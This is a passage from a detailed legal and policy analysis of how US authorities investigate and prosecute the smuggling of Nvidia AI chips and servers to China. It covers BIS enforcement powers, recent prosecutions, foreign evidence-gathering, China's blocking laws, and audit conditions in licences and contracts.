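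The Entity List suits a company that BIS wants to cut off indefinitely. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, and sometimes the Treasury, adds a company by majority vote. The committee needs reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. It doesn't need to show that the company committed a crime. Removal takes a unanimous vote, and a court challenge would be as unlikely to succeed as FedEx's was.

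The denial order and the Entity List both apply to named parties. They can ruin an established cloud company that has buildings, lenders and a sales contract with Nvidia, but a trader who loses one shell company can register another, which BIS has to discover before it can list it. Sellers can also act on their own. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after investigators asked for its records.

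These measures have little effect on the 40 servers already in China. Their owner loses access to official repairs and spare parts but would need few of either. At the 0.45 percent annual failure rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, one or two of the servers' 320 chips would need replacing each year.

### Fines, arrests and wiretaps

The maximum civil fine for each violation is about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If the 40 servers cost $300,000 each, the limit would be $24 million. BIS can usually fine a company that didn't know about the violation, as FedEx learned. BIS must offer a formal hearing, one of the few protections that ECRA keeps from ordinary administrative law, and must bring the case within five years of the violation. Most companies settle. BIS can also ban a company from exporting, which a server maker may fear more than the fine.

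To win a criminal conviction, prosecutors have to prove that the defendant acted wilfully, which roughly means knowing that the conduct was illegal. The maximum penalty for an individual is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation. Prosecutors usually add smuggling charges, which carry up to ten years, and sometimes money laundering charges.

ECRA also lets BIS agents carry firearms, execute warrants and make arrests. For undercover work, BIS can lease buildings, set up a company, run it commercially and spend its income on the operation, free of many of the usual rules on federal property and contracts. It could, for example, run a small freight forwarder and wait for smugglers to hire it. If BIS later sells or closes a company with a net value above $50,000, it has to inform the Comptroller General, the head of GAO. BIS agents can offer a suspect the chance to commit a crime,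 but a defendant can plead entrapment if the agents talked them into it.

The wiretap power is in section 2516 of the federal criminal code, not section 4820. Section 2516 lists the crimes for which a judge may authorise a wiretap, and the same part of ECRA that contains section 4820 amended it. A senior Justice Department official must approve the application. The judge must find probable cause and that ordinary methods have failed, are too dangerous or are unlikely to work. Each order lasts at most 30 days, though the judge can extend it. Wiretaps may be less useful here than they once were, because smugglers use encrypted messaging apps. Investigators can more easily read those messages on a seized phone or get them from someone in the group.

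### The main prosecutions

#### Operation Gatekeeper

The public record is fullest for Operation Gatekeeper. In February 2025, BIS seized a shipment of Nvidia circuit boards with incorrect shipping papers in Atlanta, according to CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*. In May, agents received information about China-bound pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse. According to *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a BIS agent's sworn statement, they visited two days later with an undercover colleague and saw people relabelling the chips. BIS detained the chips and moved them to a government-controlled warehouse.

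Detaining the chips then drew out people the agents might never have found through documents. Strangers kept phoning about the missing chips. The intended recipient thought the undercover agent had stolen them, and a middleman offered $1 million for their release, subject to an inspection. Six inspectors came about two weeks later. At least four worked for a Virginia company run by Benlin Yuan, a Canadian citizen.

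BIS had also sent a detention notice to a man who presented himself as the owner's lawyer. Yuan and others allegedly responded by working out a false story to get the chips released. An employee of Yuan's company agreed to help investigators and told them about another batch of chips the company had stored.

So far, Alan Hao Hsu and the company he owns, Hao Global, have been convicted, after both pleaded guilty in October 2025. They exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. CyberScoop reports that the total was more than 7,000 chips.

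Much of that never left the United States. Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China* reports that Hsu and the company paid their supplier $53 million, and that prosecutors estimate about $50 million worth of chips reached China. Epoch AI attributes 1,776 H100s to the company, which would match the $50 million estimate at about $28,000 each. The government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash across the wider network, according to MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025).

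Yuan and Fanyue Gong, whose New York company allegedly handled the relabelling, have pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China. Government policy has complicated the case. On the day the Justice Department announced it, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to China. Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reports that the Houston judge later ordered prosecutors to produce internal White House records on that policy, then withdrew the demand and delayed the trial in June 2026.

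Elly Rostoum, a former National Security Council staffer, argued to CyberScoop that the change of policy shouldn't matter much legally, because an exporter who needed a licence in early 2025 and didn't have one broke the rules at the time. Jurors may still wonder how dangerous an H200 can be if the government now approves its sale.

#### Supermicro

The biggest case by value is the March 2026 indictment of Supermicro's co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, its Taiwan manager Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and the broker Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. A Southeast Asian company allegedly bought $2.5 billion in servers at their direction, and at least $510 million worth of those servers went to China in about three weeks in April and May 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. The evidence includes the security-camera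 footage of the dummy servers and encrypted messages about quantities and delivery addresses in China.

The Commerce Department's inspection came months too late to save those servers, but it helped produce a new charge because Sun allegedly made false statements to the Commerce officer. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice. The plea agreement requires Sun to testify if prosecutors ask, and sentencing is set for September 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Two of Sun's bank accounts are frozen.

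Liaw pleaded not guilty in April, as Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reports, and is due in court in May 2027. Chang is still at large. Prosecutors haven't charged Supermicro, which says it has cut ties with all three. Sun's plea makes the government's account much more credible, but the allegations against Liaw and Chang remain unproven.

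#### Other cases

In November 2025, prosecutors in Tampa charged four people with using a supposed estate agency to buy chips for China. The group allegedly exported 400 A100s and received $3.89 million from China. Officers stopped two later shipments, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers and one of 50 H200s, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens And Chinese Nationals Arrested For Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). The government is seeking forfeiture of the 50 H200s. The indictment charges all four with conspiracy to launder money, so bank records are presumably important evidence.

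In a Georgia case from March 2026, no chips seem to have moved. Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English allegedly tried to buy 750 servers for about $170 million in the name of a Thai company. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, the Californian seller noticed that someone on an email thread ran a company based in China. The chipmaker then tried to confirm the Thai buyer but couldn't. The sale fell through, although English had already paid more than $20 million. A second order for 500 servers also fell through.

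Prosecutors brought charges two years later, using emails, signed statements about where the servers were going, and text messages. In one message Zheng allegedly assured Kelly that "no one can hold it as evidence". The signed statements help prosecutors because they are evidence of a specific written lie rather than only a vague plan. A conspiracy charge doesn't require a completed export. All three defendants are presumed innocent.

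The newest case before December was that of Greg Lui, a Californian arrested on 1 October 2026, and the claims against him are also only allegations. According to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), Lui allegedly smuggled more than $300 million worth of servers to China through third countries, and the FBI says the Chinese government was the customer. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that about $176 million of that shows up in wire payments.

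*Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China* (Clough, 2026) reports that a Chinese national living in southern California pleaded guilty in January 2026 to conspiring to export AI chips worth "tens of millions of dollars". The description fits the ALX Solutions case. Taiwan has also charged nine people over AI server exports to China, including one Nvidia employee and two Supermicro employees (ABC News, *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China*, 2026). EconoTimes reports that 74 of the 130 servers in that case allegedly entered China.

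In its announcements of the Supermicro, Tampa and Lui cases, the Justice Department doesn't explain what first made investigators suspicious. Protecting an informant or an intelligence source would be a good reason to leave this out, but the omission makes it hard for anyone outside the government to judge which ways of detecting missing chips deserve more money.

### Do these powers recover chips?

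In a joint statement in mid-November, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants in six investigations and "billions of dollars' worth" of alleged smuggling. They didn't list the cases, but the six American cases above also have 17 defendants (16 people and one company). At least four of the 17 have pleaded guilty. The count predates the Megaspeed indictment, which PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reported in December.

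"Billions" seems to depend on counting all $2.5 billion of the Supermicro purchases. The amounts that prosecutors specifically say reached China are much lower.

| Case | Reached China, by prosecutors' account | Stopped or seized |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | At least $510 million | None known |
| Lui | More than $300 million | None known |
| Operation Gatekeeper | About $50 million | More than $50 million, including cash |
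| Tampa | 400 A100s | 50 H200s and ten supercomputers |
| Georgia | Nothing | Orders for 1,250 servers, which never went through |

If the 400 A100s were worth roughly the $3.89 million that the Tampa group received, about $864 million worth of hardware reached China in these cases. At around $23,000 each, the price of Hsu's chips, Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents comes to about $15 billion, so the prosecutions cover about 6 percent of it. This slightly overstates the share, because a server's price includes more than its chips. Counting the whole $2.5 billion from Supermicro would raise the share to about 19 percent.

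Recovery looks no better. Excluding the Georgia orders, which the sellers stopped, the government seized about $50 million in property, some of it cash, against the $864 million that got away. That is also around 6 percent of the total. Prosecutors may have made seizures they haven't announced, but a few more pallets wouldn't change the percentage much. The known recoveries and interceptions took place before the hardware reached China, and none of the announcements describes a chip being returned from there.

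So these powers mainly punish people, and any larger effect has to come through deterrence, which is hard to achieve with fines. If BIS fined every case that Epoch assumes comes to light, about a quarter of the total, and always charged twice the value of the goods, a smuggler would expect to lose roughly half the value of each shipment. At the 6 percent that prosecutors have reached, the expected loss would be about 12 percent. Kelly allegedly described the trade as worth "millions of dollars in profits per order", and many smugglers would probably accept that risk.

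They may not even have to pay. Dennis reports that Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, described Hao Global as "a shell company that had virtually no assets or resources". Prison is a more serious threat to someone like Hsu, who lives in Texas and faces up to ten years.

Large companies have more to lose, but past penalties have sometimes been too small for them to notice. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*, reports that Supermicro had already broken export rules on Iran. It pleaded guilty in 2006 and paid a criminal fine of $150,000, less than the price of one modern AI server. That case is twenty years old, so it is only weak evidence that small fines fail to deter companies.

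The Georgia case is better evidence that the threat of penalties can work on sellers. Six hundred of the servers in the first order contained controlled chips. If each held eight, that is about 4,800 chips, many more than officers intercepted in Tampa. The seller and the chipmaker kept them out of China by asking who the customer was, before any agent needed a warrant. They had a commercial reason to complete the $170 million sale, and the risk of breaking export rules was presumably a large part of why they didn't.

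For chips that have already left, the government would do better to focus on the first few days, when a detention or recall order can still stop a shipment at an airport or on a ship. After that, American officials depend on the government of whichever place the chips, documents or suspect are in, as they do with Chang, who prosecutors say lives in Taiwan.

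## Evidence and hardware in other countries

Suppose the 40 missing servers passed through a warehouse in Malaysia, and the delivery log, the warehouse manager and perhaps some of the machines are still there. The EAR apply to those servers wherever they go, but BIS's power to search for and seize them ends at the US border.

### Making rules and enforcing them

International law separates a state's power to make rules about events abroad from its power to enforce them there. States make such rules fairly often. Under the EAR, a Malaysian distributor needs an American licence to resell a controlled server to a buyer in Shenzhen, even if no American takes part in the sale. Other governments may resent this requirement, but it doesn't send American officials into their territory.

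A state needs another state's consent to enforce its laws on that state's territory. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, stated this principle in the *Lotus* case of 1927. A BIS agent who broke into a warehouse in Malaysia would be committing burglary under Malaysian law, even if the missing chips were inside.

The U.S. Code authorises BIS to investigate abroad only "consistent with applicable law". The Constitution is a smaller obstacle to searching foreigners' property abroad. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), American drug agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico with the Mexican police's approval but no American warrant, and the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment didn't apply. BIS agents could probably search a Malaysian trader's warehouse without an American warrant too, but they would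 need Malaysia's permission, which a warrant couldn't replace.

Mailing a subpoena abroad can itself count as enforcement. In 1980 the D.C. Circuit refused to enforce an investigative subpoena that the Federal Trade Commission had sent by registered mail to the glass maker Saint-Gobain in Paris. Because a subpoena orders its recipient to act under threat of punishment, the court required clear permission from Congress. Congress later gave the commission that permission. Section 4820 lets BIS subpoena "any person" but doesn't mention serving anyone abroad, so a Malaysian distributor with no American office could probably ignore a BIS subpoena mailed to it.

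BIS can therefore ask the host government for help, or it can apply pressure through something within American reach, such as a parent company, a bank account or the buyer's next order of chips.

### Asking the host country

An end-use check is usually the simplest official way to get evidence abroad, and BIS can sometimes arrange one within weeks. The officer sees only what the company and the host government have agreed to show. The officer can ask where missing servers went, but can't open a locked room, make the manager answer or take a server away. In China, the Ministry of Commerce arranges the visits under a 2004 understanding, so BIS can't make surprise visits there.

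Police and customs officers can also help each other informally. American law enforcement agencies keep staff at many embassies, and a call to a Malaysian customs contact might establish within a day whether 38 crates left for Hong Kong. The contact can share what is already in the files. But Malaysian officers generally need to suspect an offence under Malaysian law before they can search the warehouse or seize the servers. American prosecutors may also have to get the same facts again through a formal request before they can use them at trial.

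Informal help depends on goodwill on both sides. Singapore's police repeatedly asked American agencies for help with Supermicro during their Megaspeed inquiry and received little, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026).

#### Mutual legal assistance

Mutual legal assistance is the formal procedure by which one state asks another to gather evidence, usually under a treaty. A prosecutor in Houston who wanted the Malaysian warehouse's records would send a request to the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs, which would check it and pass it to Malaysia's Attorney General. The Attorney General's staff would ask a local court or the police to collect the records, which would come back along the same route.

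The great advantage of a formal request to Malaysia is that its officials can use their own legal powers to search a building, question a witness or seize hardware, and the evidence should arrive in a form that an American court will accept. However, *Congress Expands Subpoena Power Over Non-U.S. Financial Institutions* describes the process as cumbersome, slow and dependent on the other country's willingness to reply. A White House review group reported in 2013 that foreign requests to the United States took about ten months on average, and there is little reason to expect American requests about chips to be answered much faster. Prosecutors waiting for a reply can ask a judge to pause the five-year time limit for bringing charges, for up to three years, but the chips can still be moved during that time.

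Many countries also help only if the conduct would be a crime under their own law. Sending an H100 to China without an American licence may not break the law in the country receiving the request, but lying to a server maker about the final customer is fraud almost everywhere. A prosecutor should therefore base the request on the false statement.

Mutual legal assistance treaties mostly cover criminal matters, so BIS usually can't use them in a civil inquiry into chips that are merely unaccounted for.

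Even in a strong criminal case, American investigators may be unable to get evidence from China. A Justice Department official told a court in 2019 that the United States had made 50 requests to China for bank records over the previous decade. China produced no relevant records in response to 35 of them, and American officials considered most of the other 15 responses inadequate or late.

### Going through a company in the United States

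A court can order a company under its jurisdiction to produce records that the company controls, even if they are abroad. An American server maker normally controls the files of a subsidiary it owns in Malaysia, so BIS can subpoena the American parent for them. Records held by a parent company in Singapore are harder to get, because its American sales office may have no right to demand them. If it doesn't, investigators need to show that the parent itself does enough business in the United States for a court to have jurisdiction over it.

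This route can take weeks if the company cooperates and years if it fights. In the early 1980s, a grand jury investigating tax evasion demanded records from Marc Rich, a Swiss commodities trading company with an American subsidiary. The Second Circuit upheld the order in 1983, and a judge fined the company $50,000 a day. Swiss authorities then seized many of the documents to keep them in the country. The company paid about $21 million in fines, but prosecutors still didn't get everything they wanted.

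Prosecutors similarly use subpoenas to get bank records held abroad. In a case from the same period, they got records from the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas by serving a grand jury subpoena on the Bank of Nova Scotia's Miami branch. Lawyers still call these Bank of Nova Scotia subpoenas. They work only if the bank has an American branch, and a prosecutor must first get approval from the Office of International Affairs because the subpoena may anger the other government.

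#### Subpoenas to foreign banks

Under 31 U.S.C. 5318(k), part of the Patriot Act of 2001, the Attorney General or the Treasury Secretary can subpoena a foreign bank that has no American branch if it has a correspondent account, which is an account at an American bank that it uses to make dollar payments. Most banks that handle international trade have one.

The subpoena power originally covered only records related to the correspondent account. The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 extended it to "any account at the foreign bank", including records kept abroad, according to Lawfare. The subpoena must relate to a federal crime, a breach of the bank-secrecy rules, a civil forfeiture case or a special measure against money laundering. A wilful breach of ECRA is a federal crime, so chip smuggling qualifies. BIS's civil inquiries don't qualify, and BIS can't issue these subpoenas itself.

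The 2020 law also made it harder for foreign banks to refuse a subpoena. Arnold & Porter's *NDAA Expands DOJ and Treasury Authority* (2021) reports that a conflict with foreign secrecy law can no longer be the sole basis for cancelling such a subpoena, and that the bank can owe up to $50,000 for each day it refuses. The bank also may not warn the customer. The Treasury or the Attorney General can order American banks to close the foreign bank's correspondent account, and it would then lose much of its dollar business. That threat is frightening to a small bank in Labuan, but the government would probably hesitate to use it against one of China's largest banks because of the disruption to ordinary trade.

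Bank records would show who paid for the 40 servers, and perhaps which Chinese company supplied the money, but not where the servers are. A smuggler can also hide the source of payment by using yuan, cash or cryptocurrency for the part of the deal that doesn't involve an American seller.

### When foreign law forbids disclosure

The closest precedent for a fight over Chinese records is *In re Sealed Case*, which the D.C. Circuit decided in July 2019. In December 2017, prosecutors demanded records from three Chinese banks that had handled money for a Chinese company, by then defunct. They didn't suspect the banks of a crime. The government believed the company had been a front for a North Korean state entity. The company had made more than $100 million in dollar payments over about three years.

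The court kept the banks' names secret. Bloomberg Law's *Contempt Against Chinese Banks in N.K. Sanctions Case Is Upheld* (2019) reports that they appear to be China Merchants Bank, Bank of Communications and Shanghai Pudong Development Bank, all among China's ten largest.

Two of the three banks had American branches and received grand jury subpoenas. American courts had jurisdiction over them because they had agreed to it when they opened those branches. The third bank had only correspondent accounts and received a Patriot Act subpoena. It argued that it had no real connection with Washington, where the case was being heard. The appeals court considered its connections with the whole country, because the Patriot Act lets officials serve a subpoena anywhere in the United States.

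That bank also argued that the subpoena was too broad. At the time, the law covered only records related to an American correspondent account, and prosecutors wanted some records of transactions that hadn't passed through one. The court sided with prosecutors because the front company seemed to exist only to obtain dollars, so all of its banking served that purpose. Prosecutors have not needed this argument since the 2020 amendment.

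The hardest issue was that Chinese law barred the banks from handing over the records outside the treaty process. American courts deal with such conflicts by weighing several factors based on comity, or respect for other states' laws. The table shows how the court weighed them and how they might apply if prosecutors wanted a Chinese bank's records of the payment for the 40 servers.

| Factor | In the North Korea case | In a chip case |
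|---|---|---|
| Importance of the records | They were the foundation of the investigation | High if only the payments identify the real buyer |
| Precision of the demand | Particular accounts, 2012 to 2017 | Good if prosecutors name the account and the order |
| Where the records originated | China, which favoured the banks | China, which favours the bank |
| Other ways to get them | A treaty request would probably fail | Much the same, unless China's record has improved |
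| The two states' interests | Stopping nuclear weapons outweighed bank secrecy | A strong American interest, though weaker than in 2019 |
| Hardship for the recipient | Slightly favoured the banks | More clearly favours the bank |
| Good faith | Favoured the banks | Depends on the bank's conduct |

The district judge gave the most weight to the national interests. China's Ministry of Justice wrote to the judge promising to handle a treaty request promptly. American officials had gone to China twice to negotiate but never made the request, and the judge accepted that a request would probably have been futile. The appeals court called the decision a hard one and found no reason to reverse it.

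In a similar case in 1987, the same appeals court refused to punish a foreign state-owned bank that would have had to break the law of the country where it kept its records to hand them over. The prosecutors in that case were pursuing an ordinary domestic crime, and they could question the bank's manager about some of the facts. In 2019, the court justified a different result by citing the nuclear threat and the lack of any other source for the information.

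Prosecutors in a chip case would cite national security, on which judges usually defer to the government. The bank's lawyers would point out that the government now licenses the sale of H200s to China. That argument would be fairly strong if the missing servers contained H200s and much weaker if they contained B200s. Prosecutors would also struggle if they wanted records from Malaysia, because they couldn't cite China's poor record as a reason to skip the treaty.

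Winning in court didn't produce the records quickly. In April 2019, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held all three banks in contempt for missing a 28 March deadline. It set a fine of $50,000 a day for each bank but suspended the fines while they appealed. The appeals court ruled 19 months after the subpoenas. Each fine would come to about $18 million a year, which a bank of that size can afford.

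### China's blocking laws

China has two overlapping sets of laws that can stop a company from helping American investigators. One restricts the transfer of evidence, and the other punishes companies for carrying out foreign sanctions.

The main law at issue in the banks' case was the International Criminal Judicial Assistance Law of 2018, which forbids institutions and individuals in China to give evidence to foreign authorities for a criminal case without official approval. The Data Security Law of 2021, which also covers civil investigations, forbids anyone to give data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without approval. Fines for serious breaches reach 5 million yuan, or about $700,000. The Personal Information Protection Law, also from 2021, has a similar rule for personal data. Under the Export Control Law of 2020, companies may not send export-control information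 abroad if doing so could endanger national security.

A Chinese data centre that gave BIS its rack inventory, customer list and access logs could therefore break several Chinese laws. Those laws allow disclosure with the Chinese government's approval, but that government objects to the American controls.

China's measures against foreign sanctions are growing faster. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) traces them from 2020, when the Ministry of Commerce created its Unreliable Entity List of foreign companies it can punish. Blocking rules from January 2021 let the ministry forbid compliance with a particular foreign law and let a Chinese company sue a business partner that complies anyway. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 added asset freezes and visa bans.

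In March 2025, new regulations under that law added bans on data transfers, exit bans on individuals and seizure of intellectual property. China also used its older powers more often, adding 67 entities to the Unreliable Entity List in 2025, up from three in 2024. One private claim over foreign sanctions settled for 99.7 million yuan.

Two decrees from April 2026 go further. Decree 834, on supply chains, restricts "investigations and other information collection activities" by foreign entities in China. Morgan Lewis sees a direct conflict between the decree and the supply-chain checks that European and American rules require, and advises companies to consider pausing or adjusting their audits. A chip seller's visit to a Chinese customer to count H200s could easily fall under this restriction, although the decree does not specifically mention AI chips.

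Decree 835 targets what China considers improper extraterritorial jurisdiction. According to Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026), this covers foreign measures that violate international law and harm China's interests or the rights of its citizens and organisations. White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* notes that the decree covers enforcement actions as well as laws, so Chinese officials could apply it to a subpoena or a BIS inspection.

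The decree also lets the government put people and companies on a new "Malicious Entity List" if they promote or help carry out such measures, and it refers to criminal liability. It claims authority over conduct with an "appropriate connection" to China, a phrase it doesn't define. A compliance manager in Singapore who cuts off a Chinese customer after a BIS request might have reason to worry. Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* reports that the Ministry of Commerce has since issued its first blocking order against US sanctions.

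These changes weaken part of the reasoning in the 2019 decision. The judge thought serious punishment of the banks unlikely because Chinese penalties had been rare and modest, and because the state owned much of each bank. State ownership may still protect the banks, but a private data-centre company or a foreign chip seller lacks that protection, and its lawyers could now show a judge many recent examples of Chinese enforcement. Morgan Lewis says that, as of April, the ministries had issued no detailed guidance on either decree, so a company can't easily tell what it can safely do.

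### Audit rights in licences and contracts

A buyer can agree in advance to let someone count the chips. BIS can make this a condition of an export licence, and a seller can put it in the sales contract.

A licence condition has the force of US law. If a Malaysian data centre accepts 5,000 chips on condition that it admits inspectors and then turns them away, BIS can revoke the licence or refuse the next one without proving that anyone diverted a chip. Until the November rule, most sales in Southeast Asia didn't need a licence, so BIS couldn't attach conditions to them. It can now do so for sales to Malaysian, Singaporean, Thai and Indonesian companies, but American-owned companies are exempt, which leaves a large part of the market subject only to reporting.

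Even if a company waives its right to refuse a visit, the inspectors still need consent from the host government, such as Malaysia's.

A private auditor working for the seller can often avoid that problem. The auditor enters the site under the contract, checks serial numbers, switches on some of the servers and sends a report to the seller in California. The report on a warehouse in Malaysia is then an American company's business record, which BIS can subpoena. Some countries object if the auditor is in effect working for a foreign government. Switzerland, for example, makes it a crime to carry out official acts for a foreign state on Swiss soil without permission. If BIS has asked for the audit, the seller should get local advice before sending anyone.

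A bigger weakness of contracts is that they bind only the companies that sign them. If a server maker sells to a distributor in Singapore, which sells to a data centre in Malaysia, which sells 40 servers to a trader, the server maker has no right to inspect the trader's warehouse unless each sale passed the audit clause on to the next buyer. US rules can bind companies further along the chain. Morrison Foerster points out that the new controls on remote rental apply to later changes of use even if the current holder took no part in the original deal. BIS can hold the trader to those rules without a contract, but it still can't enter the warehouse.

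A useful clause would therefore do several things:

- let the seller or an independent auditor visit at short notice and test the equipment
- allow the auditor to give the results to BIS
- require the buyer to report every move or resale by serial number
- require the next buyer to accept the same terms
- let the seller stop deliveries, software support and repairs if the buyer refuses

Deliveries and support matter most to a buyer. Suing a shell company in Hong Kong for breach of contract would take years and probably recover nothing. Sellers may also be reluctant to use the audit clause against a large customer, so BIS would do better to require audits than to leave the decision to sales staff.

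### Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and the UAE

All four places have reasons to cooperate with Washington, but they differ in what their own officials can do when chips go missing.

| | Local law on sending AI chips onward | Formal route for US requests |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Doesn't enforce US controls, but prosecutes fraud and false declarations | No general treaty; local law allows help on a reciprocal basis |
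| Malaysia | Permit required for US AI chips since July 2025 | Treaty |
| Taiwan | Permit required for strategic high-technology goods | A 2002 agreement between the two sides' unofficial offices |
| UAE | Controls on goods with weapons uses | Treaty signed in 2022 |

#### Singapore

Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it expects companies to take them into account and prosecutes those that lie. According to its Ministry of Home Affairs, four people and four companies were charged between February 2025 and July 2026 with offences including fraud in buying servers. Each fraud offence carries up to 20 years in prison. Someone who sends honestly labelled chips to China may commit no crime in Singapore, but someone who tells the server maker that the chips will stay in Malaysia can face a longer maximum sentence than American smuggling charges carry.

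Singapore's government has become more accommodating since the November rule. *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help American officials carry out checks in the country. A week later, he spoke of working out "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement", but didn't give details (Wong, 2026, *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). Governments rarely let foreign agents conduct searches and seizures on their territory, so the mechanism will more likely consist of arranged visits and shared records.

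BIS may need records from Singapore more than anything else. Tham cites 2025 figures showing that Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales but only 1 percent of the chips' use. Most of the hardware goes directly to other countries. An inspector in Singapore would find few of the servers but could learn who ordered them, who paid and where the seller was told to send them.

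#### Malaysia

Since July 2025, Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act has required a permit to export or transship American high-performance AI chips, with at least 30 days' notice to the authorities. Malaysian customs can therefore stop an undeclared shipment to Hong Kong under Malaysian law, which is far better for investigators than asking officers to enforce an American rule. The permit requirement also helps with formal requests for evidence, because the conduct is now an offence in both countries.

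The permit rule's effectiveness depends on inspections, because a smuggler who declares servers as "computer parts" won't apply for a permit, and Malaysia's ports handle enormous volumes of real computer parts. The customs gap that Juniewicz found covers 2024 and 2025 together, so it doesn't show whether the rule has reduced smuggling. Malaysia also promised in an October 2025 trade agreement to align with US export controls, but the permit rule gives customs officers something more definite to enforce.

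#### Taiwan

Taiwan can do the most with its own criminal law. It requires permits for exporting strategic high-tech goods and can imprison people who send them to restricted destinations without a permit. In June 2025, it added Huawei and SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, to its control list. The prosecution of nine people, including Nvidia and Supermicro employees, over AI servers suggests Taiwan's prosecutors will use these powers against insiders at major suppliers as well as small traders.

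Much of the evidence is also in Taiwan, because factories there make the chips and assemble many of the servers. American prosecutors can ask for it under the 2002 agreement. Getting suspects is harder because the United States and Taiwan have no extradition treaty. Chang, the Supermicro manager still at large, may therefore be less likely to face an American court if he is in Taiwan than if he is in Malaysia, though Taiwan could prosecute him itself.

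#### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE depends most on future American approvals. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. G42 and its partners plan a five-gigawatt data-centre campus, which will need many more chips over several years. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule restored licence requirements for the group of countries that includes the UAE, so BIS can keep setting conditions.

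That makes it relatively easy to demand inspections at the big, approved sites. It has less effect on traders in Dubai's free zones, who don't need approval for a campus and have long rerouted goods to sanctioned countries. The UAE focuses its controls on goods with possible weapons uses and has no extradition treaty with the United States. The American government also wants Emirati investment, which may make it slow to punish a refusal.

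### Should refusing access stop further sales?

If BIS can't enter a foreign buyer's building, it can refuse to approve more chip exports to that buyer until it gets access. The case for making this refusal automatic is strong. BIS has no other quick way to put pressure on the buyer, which has no right to American chips. An automatic refusal also wouldn't require BIS to prove diversion, which is difficult when the evidence is inside the building.

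When a host government blocks a check on a company, BIS's 2022 policy gives the company about four months before it goes on the Entity List. A buyer that takes 500 eight-chip servers a month could receive another 16,000 chips in that time. BIS already has the power to stop the deliveries within a day by sending the seller an "is informed" letter, but it doesn't have to send one, so a valuable customer may get more time than a small one.

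An honest company may have a reason to refuse. Its customers' contracts may forbid visitors, or it may be a bank or hospital supplier with sensitive data in the racks. How much a refusal should count against the company depends on how often honest companies refuse. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of the companies BIS wants to visit have diverted chips, that 60 percent of those refuse, and that 3 percent of honest companies also refuse. Then about half the companies that refuse have diverted chips:

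(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.03) ≈ 0.51

A 51 percent chance that a company is guilty is more than enough to justify holding back its next shipment, but it doesn't justify a fine, because nearly half of the companies fined on that basis would be innocent.

If the host government blocks every visit, honest companies and smugglers refuse at the same rate, and the chance that a company refusing a visit is smuggling stays at 5 percent. BIS can still reasonably stop sales to limit risk, because it can't check what happens to the chips, but it shouldn't treat the refusal as evidence of guilt. The same applies when a Chinese buyer refuses because Decree 834 or the Data Security Law forbids cooperation. The buyer may be telling the truth about the law, but BIS still has no way to find the chips.

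A shell company could evade the pause as easily as it evades a listing. To prevent that, BIS would have to extend the pause to the company's owners and affiliates, and require sellers to check new customers against them. Even then, the pause would mostly affect established data-centre companies. Verifying them is worthwhile even though it won't catch every trader, because they hold far more chips at any one time than a shell company does.

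Another objection is that a cut-off pushes buyers towards Chinese chips. A buyer that expects monthly inspections may well consider Huawei instead. But each buyer can end the cut-off by letting inspectors in, and most large operators already accept audits from customers, insurers and lenders. If American chips were even slightly better than the alternatives, one more audit would be worthwhile.

A sensible rule would pause new shipments to the company on the day it refuses, then give it two weeks to propose another way to prove that it has the chips. An independent auditor could visit in place of BIS, or the company could move its customers' data off a random sample of servers before a test. If the company still refused, BIS would begin the listing process. The pause would end as soon as somebody verified the chips. The company should also be able to ask for a quick review of the pause by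 an official who didn't order it, because ordinary courts offer little protection against BIS's decisions.

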